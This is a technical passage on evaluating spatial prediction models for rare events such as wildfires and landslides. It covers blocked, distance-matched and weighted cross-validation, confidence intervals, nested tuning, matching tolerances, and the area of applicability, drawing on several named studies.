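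Pooling can also raise ROC-AUC if the folds have very different fire rates, as in the earlier example of a dry and a wet region.

Leave-pair-out validation avoids comparing scores from different models. The researcher holds out one event and one non-event, trains on everything else, and checks which of the two gets the higher score. ROC-AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly. With 1,000 fires and 999,000 non-fires, this would require almost a billion models. A team could hold out pairs of blocks instead, and ten blocks with fires and 90 without would require 900 models.

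Another problem with PR-AUC is that its chance level changes with each fold's prevalence. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) warns that plain averaging can then give an overly optimistic score. It recommends first rescaling each fold's PR-AUC so that the lowest possible value at that prevalence becomes 0. This does little for rare events, because at 1% prevalence the lowest possible PR-AUC is about 0.005, half the chance level, so the rescaled chance level still varies with prevalence.

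Prevalence can vary widely between folds even in a careful design. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) used six spatially blocked folds in which the share of old-growth forest ranged from 14% to 29%. The study pooled the held-out predictions and reported 95% intervals. For a fire model, a sensible default is to balance the number of fires across folds, pool the counts for recall and precision, and average ROC-AUC over folds, giving more weight to folds with more fires.

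### How many independent events the test contains

Suppose ten fires cover 100 pixels each, and the model flags every pixel of seven fires and none of the other three. Recall is 0.70 whether the researcher counts fires or pixels, but the uncertainty is very different. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured recall, n the number of independent events and z = 1.96. With ten fires the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.89. If the researcher treats the 1,000 pixels as independent, it runs from 0.67 to 0.73.

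Most real cases lie between these extremes, because a model may catch part of a fire. If each fire has m pixels and the correlation between the model's successes on two pixels of the same fire is ρ, the effective number of events is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation within a fire (ρ) | Effective number of events | 95% interval for a recall of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.67–0.73 |
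| 0.1 | 92 | 0.60–0.78 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 0.53–0.83 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.40–0.89 |

Even a weak correlation between events makes the effective sample much smaller than the event count, and having many cell-days without events doesn't help. The Alberta test set of Phelps and Woolford has 291,312 cell-days but only 193 with a fire. If a model caught 70% of those fires, the confidence interval for its recall would run from 0.63 to 0.76, provided the fires were independent. Phelps and Woolford calculate that swapping the two highest-ranked predictions, one a fire and the other not, can change PR-AUC by 0.0039, which is large compared with their models' low scores.

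ROC-AUC and PR-AUC have no such simple formula, and false alarms cluster as well as fires. The block bootstrap gives an interval for any score:

1. Collect the held-out predictions for all blocks.
2. If there are B blocks, draw B of them at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the score from all the units in the drawn blocks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
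5. Take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

To compare two models, the researcher scores both on the same blocks in each draw and records the difference. If the blocks are too small to contain whole fires, the interval will be too narrow.

The block bootstrap is unreliable when there are very few events, because it can only reuse the fires in the test data. If the model caught all ten fires, every draw has a recall of 1 and the interval has no width, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0.72 to 1. The bootstrap also keeps the trained models fixed, so it leaves out the variation that would come from training on different fires.

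Repeatedly assigning the blocks to folds, and retraining the models each time, shows how much the score depends on the allocation. In the embeddings study, the spread in scores was as much as 0.10 in ROC-AUC for one fire. Because every repetition uses the same fires, a hundred allocations of ten fires can average out the effect of the split but give no information about an eleventh. The spread over allocations therefore can't replace an interval over events.

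### Tuning and thresholds inside the training blocks

Most models have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. Researchers tune them by trying many settings and keeping the one with the best validation score. That score is partly due to luck, which matters more when there are few events. Suppose 50 settings all have a true recall of 0.5 and each is tested on ten fires. If their results were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one setting caught eight or more fires. Real settings make similar mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but the best score is still too high.

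For this reason Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, warn against using one cross-validation for both tuning and the final score. They prefer a separate test set that follows the same splitting logic. Nested validation does this for every fold in turn:

1. Hold out one outer fold as the test set.
2. Divide the remaining blocks into inner folds, again keeping blocks whole.
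3. Score every candidate setting on the inner folds and choose the best.
4. Choose the warning threshold from that setting's predictions on the inner folds.
5. Retrain the model on all the outer training blocks and apply the threshold, unchanged, to the test fold.
6. Repeat for every outer fold.

The threshold can't come from predictions on the training data, because those scores are too confident. It can't come from the test fold either, because the best threshold for one set of ten fires will rarely be the best for the next ten.

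If the inner split is random, tuning can favour settings that memorise places. Schratz, Muenchow and colleagues (2018), in *Performance evaluation and hyperparameter tuning of statistical and machine-learning models*, tested this on a fungal disease of pine trees in the Basque Country. They had 926 trees, 223 of them infected, and grouped nearby trees into five folds. They tried 400 random settings in each fold and repeated the whole procedure with 100 fold allocations. The table gives the average ROC-AUC:

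| Model | Random test, random tuning | Blocked test, random tuning | Blocked test, blocked tuning | Blocked test, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.878 | 0.563 | 0.650 | 0.573 |
| Random forest | 0.912 | 0.698 | 0.699 | 0.704 |
| Boosted trees | 0.908 | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.583 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.872 | 0.657 | 0.624 | 0.635 |

The support vector machine, a classifier that draws a curved boundary between the classes, scored much lower with random tuning than with spatial tuning, and slightly lower than with its default settings. The random forest scored the same with either kind of tuning, and the other two models scored a little higher with random tuning. Schratz and colleagues suggest that overfitted models can still benefit from the similarity between neighbouring folds, which had no buffer between them. They recommend using the same kind of split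 for tuning as for testing, as does the documentation of the R package *mlr3spatiotempcv* (2021). Matching the splits is sound in principle, but only one of the four models clearly benefited from it in this experiment.

A later test gives stronger evidence against random tuning, but also shows how easily blocked tuning can fail. In *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025) predicted where a small gentian grows in Norway and Sweden. They scored 120 settings for each of four tree-based models by cross-validation on data from 2003 to 2018, then checked the settings on older data. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores would be 1 if cross-validation ranked the settings in the same order as the older data, and 0 if it gave no guidance.

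Random folds had an average correlation of −0.01, compared with 0.49 for blocks 422 km wide, the range estimated from variograms of the predictors. Blocks of 600 km had −0.33, so they tended to favour the worse settings. The correlations varied widely between models. Random folds gave 0.85 for one boosted-tree model, while even the 422 km blocks gave only 0.06 for the random forest. The study covers one species, and the older test data come from the same countries, so it doesn't show which folds would choose the best settings for a new region.

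Tuning is hardest when the training blocks contain almost no events. *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next* (2026) reran a 2004 contest to map a simulated release of radioactivity. Almost none of the training stations had recorded the release, and tuning selected a setting for kriging, a standard method of spatial interpolation, that predicted the same value everywhere. In another contest, which used satellite data, the inner folds imitated the real gaps left by clouds, yet errors on those folds were typically 21% below the test errors, and six models got worse after tuning.

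With ten fires and five outer folds, each outer fold leaves only eight fires for tuning, or one or two per inner fold. In that case a team may do better to try only a few plausible settings, or to use the defaults of a model that isn't sensitive to its settings. The possible gain from tuning is often small. In the old-growth study, the chosen settings typically improved PR-AUC by only 0.02 over the median setting tried.

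### How close a warning must come to count

The score depends on the matching rule even when the folds, settings and threshold are fixed. The model whose F1 rose from 0.5% to 59% in the California example was WILDFIRE-FM. Xu and colleagues trained it, a neural network, on weather, satellite fire detections, terrain and vegetation, and compared it with ten general models of the weather or the land surface. The networks forecast fire 12 hours ahead on a 5 km grid, with a new map every six hours. Training used data from June to August 2024, validation used September and testing used October.

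Every model was scored under the same three rules. Under the loosest, a predicted fire counts as a match if it is within eight cells of an actual fire and no more than three time steps earlier or later.

| Model | Share of cells flagged | F1, exact | F1, within 8 cells | F1, loosest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 0.07% | 2.06% | 29.4% | 37.4% |
| WILDFIRE-FM | 1.7% | 0.45% | 29.7% | 59.1% |
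| ClimaX | 5.7% | 0.35% | 29.8% | 60.2% |
| Prithvi-WxC | 62% | 0.06% | 7.2% | 20.2% |

AlphaEarth ranks first of the eleven models on exact score but fourth under the loosest rule. ClimaX rises from fourth to first, although its lead over WILDFIRE-FM is well within the variation between training runs. These ranks come from the paper's table of scores. They differ from the ranks in one of its charts, where AlphaEarth falls from first to sixth and ClimaX rises from ninth to second.

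The loosest rule lets a warning match a fire up to eight cells away in every direction and at any of seven time steps. That is a square 85 km wide and 2,023 possible positions. Every flagged cell near a fire counts as a hit, so a model is not penalized for surrounding one fire with dozens of warnings. Prithvi-WxC flagged 62% of all cells on average and still had an F1 of 20%. A team can see how much of a score comes from the rule by shifting the warnings to random places and dates and scoring them again.

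The right tolerance depends on how the warning will be used. A warning 40 km off may be good enough for deciding where to station aircraft, but not for directing a drone that can survey only a few cells. The tolerance matters most for scattered targets. When the same models predicted how existing fires would spread, a looser tolerance raised their scores but hardly changed their ranking.

The measure used for tuning also has to suit the rule. Xu and colleagues trained several small classifiers on top of each model and chose between them by PR-AUC or by F1. Choosing by PR-AUC lowered F1 under the loosest rule by 17 percentage points for AlphaEarth and by 9 for WILDFIRE-FM. The choice made no difference for about half of the models. The paper also describes the threshold both as the one with the best exact F1 and as the one with the best F1 under the loosest rule. These could be very different,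 so a reader can't tell which kind of warning the models were tuned to give.

### What a report should state

Phelps and Woolford set out six guidelines for models of fire occurrence:

1. **Test on data that match practice.** They recommend holding out whole years, preferably the most recent, with fires at their true rarity.
2. **Judge the ranking by PR-AUC.** McDermott and colleagues dispute this as a general rule for rare events.
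3. **Check the probabilities.** They recommend the logarithmic score, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The average absolute error is a poor choice. If 1,000 cell-days each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of fire and one burns, a model that gives the correct probability has an error of 0.002, while a model that never predicts fire has 0.001 and appears better.
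4. **Treat every score as uncertain.** They suggest a paired t-test on the errors of individual cell-days. This treats neighbouring cell-days as independent, so a block bootstrap of the difference between the models is safer.
5. **Plot the predictions.** Daily counts of predicted and observed fires, and maps for quiet and busy days, can show faults that a single score hides.
6. **Work with the people who will use the model.** Fire managers may prefer a slightly weaker model that they can understand.

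Phelps and Woolford's own models show why the first and fifth guidelines matter. They trained four of the five on equal numbers of fires and non-fires, and the three machine-learning models among those four looked excellent on a balanced test set. But plots for the full 2013 season showed that all four predicted far too many fires. Phelps and Woolford concluded that none of the five models was fit for use.

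The guidelines don't cover spatial blocking. The Alberta models had latitude and longitude as predictors and met the same cells in training and testing, which suits an agency that forecasts for its own district. A report on a blocked test should also state:

- the block size and buffer, with a map of the folds
- the number of separate events and the prevalence in each fold, and the treatment of empty folds
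- whether each score is an average over folds or comes from pooled predictions
- a confidence interval, and whether the researchers resampled pixels, blocks or whole fires to get it
- the data used for tuning and for the threshold
- the matching rule, and the share of units that the model flagged

If the researchers also publish the held-out predictions with their fold numbers, readers can recalculate the scores with a different matching rule or averaging method.

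## When blocked validation makes a model look worse than it is

A blocked test can also give a score that is too low when the held-out blocks lie further from the training data than the places where people will use the model. For example, a planning office that fills gaps between mapped slopes may have a mapped slope within a few hundred metres of almost every point. If all training data within 10 km of each held-out block is removed, the test is much harder than the office's task.

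In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case against blocking, arguing that researchers should never use it to judge a map.

### Accuracy as a property of the mapped area

Wadoux and colleagues define accuracy over a fixed set of units, such as all the grid cells of a map. If there are N cells, and each has a true value and a predicted value, the root mean squared error of the map is

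RMSE = √(sum of (predicted − true)² over all N cells / N)

Researchers can't measure every cell, so they estimate the mean squared error over all cells from a sample. The estimate is sound if they use a probability sample, in which every cell has some chance of being selected and the researchers know that chance for the cells they select. In the simplest kind, they draw cells at random with equal probability, measure the true value in each one and average the squared errors.

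Spatial autocorrelation does not bias the estimate when the test cells are drawn at random from the whole map. Once the map is finished, the error in each cell is fixed, and random selection alone determines which errors enter the sample. Some of the selected cells will lie next to training cells, where the map is probably good, but on average their share will be the same as in the whole map. A random split of existing data does not guarantee this, because it draws only from the sites the researchers happened to have.

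Blocking deliberately removes the training data near every test cell, so it scores the map as if all cells were far from any data. It may also test the model on a type of environment that the split has removed from training, although the final model will have trained on it. Wadoux and colleagues think the method has conflicting aims, because moving the test data further from the training data makes them more independent but also makes the model extrapolate more.

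### The Amazon simulation

To measure the effect, Wadoux and colleagues took an existing map of forest biomass for a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle in the Amazon basin and treated it as the truth. They selected 500 cells of 1 km as training data, trained a random forest on 28 predictors and calculated its true error over the whole rectangle. They then compared this error with the estimate from each test design. They repeated the procedure 500 times each for training cells chosen on a regular grid, at random and in clusters.

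A separate probability sample of 500 cells estimated the error correctly on average, with little variation. Random folds were nearly unbiased when the training cells lay on a grid or at random, but they underestimated the error when the cells were clustered. Both kinds of spatial test overestimated the error. Buffered leave-one-out testing with a 350 km buffer was the worst, with severe overestimates under all three ways of choosing training cells.

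The distances explain most of this. With 500 training cells spread at random over the rectangle, a typical map cell is about 28 km from the nearest one. The buffered test scored the model at distances of 350 km or more, over ten times as far. Wadoux and colleagues chose the buffer by the usual rule, slightly more than the range of the variogram, so a team that followed the textbook would have made the same mistake.

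### The cost of a probability sample when events are rare

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer accept that a probability sample is the only unbiased way to estimate a map's accuracy, but reply that researchers seldom have one. Most environmental maps rely on large databases of observations that many people collected for other purposes. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, add that these observations often form clusters and leave some areas without data. In their own simulation, Wadoux and colleagues found that this was the case in which random folds failed. They answer that researchers have already used probability samples to check global maps of land cover and biomass, and that more should do so.

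Even when a team can afford such a sample, it is less useful for rare events. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a simple random sample of 1,000 units contains one event on average. A better design samples flagged and unflagged units separately. Suppose a model flags 10,000 of a million map units as landslides, and a field team checks 500 flagged and 500 unflagged units. It finds 50 landslides in the first group and one in the second. Precision is about 50/500, or 10%, which is a useful estimate. Each flagged unit in the sample stands for 20 units on the map and each unflagged one for 1,980, so the model found about 1,000 landslide units and missed about 1,980. The estimated recall is therefore 0.34, but it would have been 1 if the team had found no landslides in the unflagged group and 0.20 if it had found two.

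The theory applies more directly to a map of something that already exists, such as landslide scars, than to a forecast. Satellites observe nearly every cell, so after a fire season researchers can score a model on all of that season's cell-days without sampling. But an agency wants to know the model's accuracy for next season, and nobody can draw a sample from a season that hasn't happened.

Both sides therefore prefer a probability sample. Both also find that random folds overstate the performance of a model trained on clustered data, and that blocked folds can understate performance when the data cover the map evenly. Mahoney and colleagues, whose simulations supported blocking, did not expect their results to apply to map accuracy. The two sides disagree mainly about clustered data without a probability sample. Wadoux and colleagues consider neither random nor spatial folds suitable for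 this case, whereas Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer think folds can work if they imitate the task the model will be used for.

### Matching the distances

One way to imitate the task is nearest-neighbour distance matching, which makes the test points lie about as far from the training data as the places on the map do. The first version, from 2022, held out one point at a time and removed its neighbours until the distances matched. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, developed a version with ordinary folds. For 4,000 strongly clustered points, it cut the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes. It works like this:

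1. List the points where the model will have to predict, such as the centres of all the map cells.
2. Measure the distance from each of these points to the nearest training point.
3. Measure the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour in the training data. If these distances are not significantly shorter than those in step 2, use random folds and stop.
4. Otherwise, group the training points into clusters by their coordinates. Repeat this with many different numbers of clusters.
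5. For each grouping, assign the clusters to folds, with neighbouring clusters in different folds.
6. Measure the distance from each training point to the nearest training point in another fold. This is the distance at which the test will score the model.
7. Keep the grouping for which the distances in step 6 are most similar to those in step 2.

The method measures similarity with the Wasserstein statistic, W, which is the average gap between distances of the same rank when both sets of distances are sorted from shortest to longest. A perfect match has a W of 0.

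Suppose a valley is 100 km long, and a team has surveyed eight sites along it, at kilometres 20, 21, 30, 31, 70, 71, 80 and 81. The map has ten cells, centred on kilometres 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The cell at kilometre 5 is 15 km from the nearest site, and the one at kilometre 25 is 4 km from it. Six cells are 4 or 5 km from a site and the other four are 14 or 15 km away, which gives an average of 8.4 km. With two folds, the team could divide the sites in three ways:

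| Division of the sites into two folds | Distance from test site to training data | Average | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate single sites (20, 30, 70, 80 against the rest) | 1 km | 1 km | 7.4 km |
| Alternate pairs (20, 21, 70, 71 against the rest) | 9 or 10 km | 9.5 km | 4.7 km |
| Lower valley against upper valley | 39 to 50 km | 44.5 km | 36.1 km |

The first division tests the model very close to its training data, and the third tests it much farther away than the map ever requires. The method would choose the second. Its W is still well above 0, because no test site is 4 km or 15 km from the training data, but its average distance is close to the right one. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues advise using four or five folds even if two match best, because a model trained on only half the data will do worse simply from having less data.

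In *Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST*, a guide to the R package that implements the method, Milà (2026) mapped Spain's average temperature and fine-particle pollution for 2019. The 195 temperature stations are spread over the whole country, so the method defaulted to random folds, and R² was 0.90 with one random draw and 0.91 with the other. The 124 pollution stations are concentrated in certain regions, and R² was 0.34 under random folds and 0.20 under matched folds. The true accuracy of the pollution map is unknown, so the example shows only the size of the correction.

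Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues tested the correction in two simulations. In the first, they predicted an artificial quantity across the Iberian Peninsula from 100 points, in five spatial arrangements from regular to strongly clustered. Matched folds estimated the error reasonably accurately in all five, while random folds failed on the clustered data and spatial folds mostly overestimated the error. In the second, of biomass across Europe, matched folds underestimated the error for the most strongly clustered data. W explained 66% of the variation in how far the estimated RMSE was from the truth in the first simulation but only 28% in the second, probably because distance on the ground is a poorer substitute for difference in environment across a continent.

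The method requires knowing in advance where the model will be applied. It also cannot always find a match, especially if the model will be used outside the training area, because the training points may be too close together to reproduce such long distances. Since the folds can differ greatly in size, the researcher should pool the predictions from all folds before calculating a score.

### Weighting the test results

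Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, correct the average instead of the folds. They hold out points with buffers of many different widths, so that the tests include both short and long distances. They describe each test by its distance to the training data and by its predictor values, sorted into a few classes, and count how often each class occurs on the map. Then they choose a weight for each test so that the weighted tests have the same share in each class as the map does:

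estimated error = sum of (weight × error) over all tests, with weights that add up to 1

In a hypothetical test of 100 points, 90 lie within 5 km of the training data, where a classifier gets 10% wrong, and 10 lie further away, where it gets 30% wrong. The plain error rate is 12%. If 40% of the map lies beyond 5 km, weighting each group by its share of the map gives 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%, or 18%. This estimate is less precise because the ten distant points carry 40% of the weight. The 100 points give the same precision as 50 equally weighted ones. This effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, where the weights sum to 1.

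Brenning and Suesse tested the method in 100 simulated landscapes, using random, clustered and environmentally biased samples. Only weighted tests with buffers were nearly unbiased for all three kinds of sample. Holding out whole clusters of points tended to overestimate the error, and random folds underestimated it for the clustered and biased samples.

Their German example shows that a model can look worse than it is even without blocking. They mapped nitrogen dioxide, a traffic pollutant, from 503 stations, half of which stand in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution is harder to predict in cities, so both random and spatial folds scored the model mostly on its hardest cases. Weighting lowered the estimated error by 15% to 35%. A lower error is plausible because the country is mostly rural, although nobody knows the true error. The estimate is also uncertain because the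 effective sample size was only 63.

Fire models are hard to weight this way. Recall is an average over fires, so the weights would have to match the conditions of future fires rather than those of all map cells. Brenning and Suesse mention rare extreme events as a case where researchers may be unable to specify the conditions of use.

### The area of applicability

No reweighting can supply conditions that are missing from the data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to mark where such conditions occur on a map. They call the rest of the map the area of applicability, meaning the area in which the validation error should hold on average. To find it:

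1. Put all predictors on the same scale by subtracting the training average and dividing by the standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model, so that irrelevant predictors hardly count.
3. For each map cell, find the distance to the most similar training point, in terms of these weighted predictors.
4. Divide it by the average distance between pairs of training points. The result is the cell's dissimilarity index.
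5. Calculate the same index for every training point, but measure only to points in other folds.
6. Set a threshold from the values in step 5, and exclude every map cell above it.

In their illustration, the most similar training point is 2.46 units away and the average distance between training points is 2.29, so the index is 2.46/2.29 = 1.07. Their threshold was the value that 95% of the training points fall below. According to *waywiser* (2023), a paper on R tools for assessing spatial models, the final version of the method uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles).

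Meyer and Pebesma checked the method on 972 simulated prediction tasks. Inside the area of applicability, the true error differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. Outside it, the true error was considerably higher.

Step 5 makes the area depend on the test design. Under random folds, each training point has a very similar point in another fold, so the threshold is low and the area is small. Blocked or matched folds raise the threshold and enlarge the area. A random-fold score may therefore be correct for cells close to the training data and wrong for the rest of the map.

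The index uses only predictors, so it can reveal covariate shift but not concept shift.

### Four sampling designs against the true error

In May 2026, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer repeated the Amazon simulation with more kinds of training data, again using a random forest to predict biomass from 28 predictors. The training points were random, biased (with some areas left out), clustered, or confined to a different region from the one the model had to map. For each design, they compared the true error with the estimates from random folds, spatial blocks, distance-matched folds and a separate random sample of the whole map. They repeated this 100 times.

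Distance-matched folds gave reliable error estimates for the first three designs. As in the original simulation, random folds tended to underestimate the error for clustered points, and spatial blocks severely overestimated it for random or nearly random points.

In the fourth design, every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, including spatial blocking. Blocks inside the training region put long distances between training and test data, but they couldn't reproduce the unfamiliar conditions of the new region. When the researchers scored only the cells within the area of applicability, the estimates matched the true error more closely. A team that plans to use its model in another region therefore can't assume that a blocked score from its own region is conservative.

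### A test on classifiers

These simulations all measure errors in continuous quantities, mostly biomass, and Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues leave classification to future work. Software can already build distance-matched folds for classification. *Block cross-validation for species distribution modelling*, a tutorial for the blockCV package, does so for records of where a species is present or absent, but this doesn't establish whether the resulting recall or precision would be accurate for rare events.

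Crop maps provide a test with yes-or-no labels, although the classes are common. *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used five European regions where farmers declare the crop on every parcel, so the true score is known. Vineyards make up 26% of the parcels in Goriška, Slovenia, and 83% in Hérault, France. The researchers drew 1,000 labelled parcels in ways that imitate real surveys, such as favouring large parcels or staying within one pilot district. They trained a classifier to separate the main crop from all others and scored it by macro-F1, the average F1 score of the two classes.

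The table shows how much each test overstated the true macro-F1, for the survey rule that caused the largest error in each region. A negative number means the test made the classifier look worse than it was.

| Region | Random folds | 5 km blocks | Distance-matched folds | Random folds, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaucluse | +0.170 | +0.166 | +0.158 | +0.067 |
| Goriška | +0.192 | +0.181 | +0.186 | +0.058 |
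| Bouches-du-Rhône | +0.111 | +0.031 | −0.035 | −0.032 |
| Hérault | +0.119 | +0.115 | +0.118 | +0.010 |
| Osnabrück | +0.026 | +0.010 | +0.024 | +0.004 |

Blocks and distance matching hardly helped in Vaucluse, Goriška and Hérault. The labels there came from the wrong kinds of parcel, and rearranging them into different folds could not add the missing kinds. Giving more weight to labelled parcels that resembled the under-sampled ones in satellite data worked much better. The main method of Zaytar and colleagues also uses the classifier's predictions on unlabelled parcels, but most of its improvement came from the weights.

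A landslide inventory that covers only slides visible from roads would have the same fault, but weighting would be harder there. For the crop maps, weighting reduced 1,000 labels to an effective sample size of only 48 to 95. If 100 of 1,000 labels were landslides and the weights had a similar effect on them, recall would be estimated from the equivalent of five to ten landslides.

### Choosing a test that imitates the deployment

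A daily fire forecast often has to generalize to new dates rather than new places. Spatial blocking would remove from the training data the local fire history that an agency forecasting for its own district will have, and could make a useful model look poor.

| Deployment | Design that imitates it | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps between training sites that cover the area evenly | Random folds that keep each landslide or fire whole | Wide blocks make the model look worse than it is |
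| Fill gaps between clustered training sites | Distance-matched folds or weighted tests with buffers, again with whole events | Neither corrects for kinds of terrain that the data lack |
| Use a finished map in an area where a team can collect new labels | Probability sample of the whole map | Recall is very uncertain when events are rare |
| Predict for unsampled patches in a familiar region, such as parks | Spatial blocks about as wide as the patches, with a buffer if the patches have one | Few blocks may contain events |
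| Forecast next season for the same cells | Temporal holdout on all cells, with a gap as long as the real delay | One test season may be unusual |
| Forecast tomorrow with a model retrained every night | Rolling forward splits, with daily retraining if computing time allows | Score new fires separately from fires that are already burning |
| Borrow a model for a region without records | Hold out whole regions, and test on later years | Scores differ widely between regions |
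| Predict for conditions missing from all the data | None; use the area of applicability to exclude these cells | Any cross-validation score is probably too high |
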